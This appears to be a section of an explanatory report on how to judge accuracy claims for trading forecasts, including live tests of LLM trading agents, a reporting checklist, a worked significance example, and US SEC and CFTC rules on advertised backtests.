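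A forward test can still succeed by luck, and someone can start twenty of them and publish one. The tester should also fix the end date before the test starts. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a live experiment in which the p-value went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and back to 0.0277 as more data came in. A tester who was free to choose when to stop could have claimed a discovery.

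A live test also cannot be repeated, because no later model can trade the same days under the same conditions. Wang repeated a backtest and found that two runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points of return apart on average. The gap between the best and worst of the six models in the 2026 period was 8.7 points. The ranking in a live contest that runs each model once may therefore depend largely on luck.

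A careful backtest on dates after a model's training cutoff may partly substitute for live forecasting. *FinForesight* (2026) compared such backtests with live forecasts of financial events and found that the scores were closer when the researchers controlled more strictly what the system could look up.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, measured how well a good backtest carries over to new data. They chose settings for 32 trading methods on 2024 data, tested the methods on 2025 and advanced the best of each type to paper trading, which uses live prices and simulated money, from 4 June to 21 September 2026. They also ran a backtest over those same months:

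| Method | 2025 backtest | 2026 paper trading | Backtest of the same 2026 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATs (a network that models links between coins) | 71.7% | −8.8% | −15.9% |
| TCN (a network for time series) | 62.9% | −33.2% | −35.2% |
| XGBoost | 41.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| LSTM | 32.9% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen (a language model asked directly for trades) | −68.6% | 37.8% | 11.4% |
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

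All eight machine-learning methods that went on to paper trading had beaten Bitcoin in 2025, but six of them then lost money. Qwen had the worst return of all 32 methods in 2025 and one of the best in 2026. For most methods the last two columns are close, so the new months lowered returns far more than the switch from simulation to an exchange did. Part of the fall was to be expected, because Yu and colleagues picked these methods for their 2025 scores. Sixteen weeks of a rising market is also too short to show which methods have skill.

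### What three live records can establish

*Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepFund, a live test of trading by language models. Nine models each managed $100,000 in five large US shares for 24 trading days, from 17 March to 17 April 2025, a period that included the April tariff shock. Only Grok 3 mini made money, gaining 1.1 per cent. The others lost between 1.9 and 8.1 per cent, while the S&P 500 fell 6.9 per cent. Most of them lost less than the index, but they also held a lot of cash.

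The researchers counted correct trades in Apple shares for two of the models. Grok was right on 12 of 21 (57 per cent) and DeepSeek on 6 of 11 (55 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for Grok runs from 37 to 76 per cent, so the test can't show whether either model had any skill. The paper calls the test "live", but trading began in March 2025 and the paper lists April 2025 as the release date of four of the nine models, including GPT-4.1. Unless the researchers had early access, they must have run those models on the first weeks of trading afterwards, which makes that part of the test a backtest. Those weeks still fell after the stated training cutoffs, so memory is an unlikely source of error.

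Barton and colleagues run trading platforms where users set up their own AI agents, and their record covers many more agents. It spans six months of 2026 but contains 90 days of trading, in two separate blocks. In the first block, 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The typical agent lost about half its money, but this is a poor measure of forecasting because every trade carried a 2.3 per cent fee and the tournament kept eliminating the weakest coin.

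The second block ran for 69 days and used mostly simulated accounts trading at live prices. The agents lost $148,000 in total before fees over the first seven weeks. In the last four days of the block, they made money on 41 per cent of their completed trades, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Four days is little data for that comparison. Stronger evidence is that none of the groups the researchers examined, by strategy, prompt or starting date, had a return clearly above zero. The simulation ignored the effect of the agents' trades on prices, so real results would probably have been worse.

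Thousands of agents do not provide thousands of independent tests when many of them make the same trade. In the first block, 1,544 agents bought the same coin within one hour. Barton and colleagues therefore treated the day as the unit of evidence, and found that margins of error based on single positions were about 2.5 times too narrow. Their record is good evidence that these agents had no edge in these markets, but weaker evidence about stronger models, because nearly all the active agents in the second block used one Qwen model.

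*Autonomous Market Intelligence* reports the most positive live result. Every night from April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers asked a leading model with web search to score each company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, from −5 to +5. A simulated portfolio bought the 20 highest-scoring shares at the next open and held them until the following open. It gained about 50 per cent, against 26 per cent for the index. The trades were feasible because the model produced the scores before the market opened.

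The analysis covers 158 trading days, and the draft reports two different sizes for the effect. In the text, the daily return beyond what market exposure and investment style explain is 0.184 per cent, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. In the tables, the figures are 0.334 per cent and 3.23. The standard error of the Sharpe ratio for a record of this length is about 1.3, so the lower ratio is only just distinguishable from zero.

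The adjustment for market exposure also looks doubtful. The portfolio's reported exposure is 0.35, meaning that it moved about a third as much as the market, which is implausibly low for a portfolio that favoured companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. This is probably because the portfolio's returns run from open to open, while the standard market series runs from close to close. If so, part of the market's own rise is counted as skill. The portfolio's lead of 24 percentage points over the index doesn't depend on this adjustment, but a tilt towards large technology shares could explain some of it.

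Recording forecasts in advance also doesn't settle how they will be evaluated. Across all companies, the scores had almost no correlation with the next day's returns, and the 20 lowest-scoring shares did not reliably do badly. The result depends on the highest-scoring shares. Portfolios of the top 10, 50 and 100 shares also made gains, so the choice of 20 was probably not just lucky. The researchers are still updating the record, and the months after the draft would be a proper test of the result.

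### A checklist for an accuracy claim

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* ends with six lines that every trading paper should report, and Baquero sets out eleven standards for Bitcoin forecasting. They overlap heavily and reduce to eight items:

1. The task (direction, return or price) and how far ahead the forecast looks.
2. The dates of the test and the number of assets, with separate results for rising, falling and sideways markets.
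3. The training cutoff of any language model, and whether the test comes after it.
4. The way the test moved through time, with all averages and scales calculated from training data only.
5. The score of a simple baseline on the same days, and a significance test of the difference.
6. The number of models, prompts and settings the builder tried, and a result corrected for that number.
7. The profit after trading costs, and the cost at which it disappears.
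8. The code, the data and the results that failed.

Baquero also recommends that when a model works by adjusting a simple forecast, such as today's price, its possible settings should include an adjustment of zero. In Baquero's preprint with Tinoco, tuning on the training data selected zero in every test period.

A seller might advertise "78 per cent accuracy over 40 days, best of our models". If these are daily forecasts of direction, 31 of 40 were correct, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 62 to 88 per cent. A random guesser would get at least 31 right about once in 2,900 tries, but the seller doesn't disclose how many models they tried. The result would remain significant at the 5 per cent level after a Bonferroni correction for up to 147 models. With about 2,000 independent random guessers, the best would get at least 31 right about half the time.

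Luck is therefore not the most likely explanation unless the search was very large. The seller doesn't give the forecast horizon, and if each forecast was for 20 days ahead, the 40 days contain only two separate outcomes. A model that always predicted "up" could then score 78 per cent in one rising market. The seller also gives no dates, baseline or costs, and doesn't say whether the 40 days were used to choose the "best" model.

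The seller could test a claim this large by recording just the next 40 daily forecasts in advance. A guesser would get 26 or more right only 4 per cent of the time, while a model that was truly right 78 per cent of the time would reach that score 98 per cent of the time.

### US rules on advertised backtests

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how investment advisers advertise backtests through its marketing rule, Rule 206(4)-1. The rule treats a backtest as "hypothetical performance", meaning results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved. An adviser may advertise such results only if it has policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience's financial situation and goals, and gives that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said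 that advisers would generally not be able to use hypothetical performance in advertisements to a mass audience.

In 2023 the SEC penalised Titan Global Capital Management, which had advertised a yearly return of up to 2,700 per cent for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan got that figure by assuming that the strategy's returns from its first three weeks would continue for a whole year.

Rule 4.41 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and similar contracts, requires a prescribed warning right next to any simulated results of a commodity trading adviser or fund operator. An equivalent warning from the industry's self-regulatory body is also acceptable. The prescribed warning states that the results do not represent actual trading and that simulated trading programs have the benefit of hindsight.

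Neither rule sets a minimum test length or expressly requires a count of the versions tried. Someone who sells Bitcoin signals on social media may fall outside both rules, depending on whether the law treats the seller as an adviser.

### The costs of strict testing

The main obstacle to forward testing is time, since a model can be obsolete years before the test confirms a small edge. Money is seldom a problem, as DeepFund's whole experiment cost about $100. Sealing off data also uses up years of history. Sarkar's holdout took three of the ten forecast years away from development and still contained only about 36 separate 21-day periods.

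Markets also change during the wait. In Sarkar's data, the rule of buying the past year's winners had negative skill over 21 days from 2016 to 2022 and positive skill from 2023 to 2025. The market may already have changed by the time a strict test ends, so even a model that passes needs continued checking.

Finally, better tests cannot make the public record complete, because a firm with a forecaster that works earns more by trading on it than by publishing it. The lack of a published, well-tested model with high accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. The same incentive gives buyers reason to ask why someone who owns such a model would sell its forecasts.
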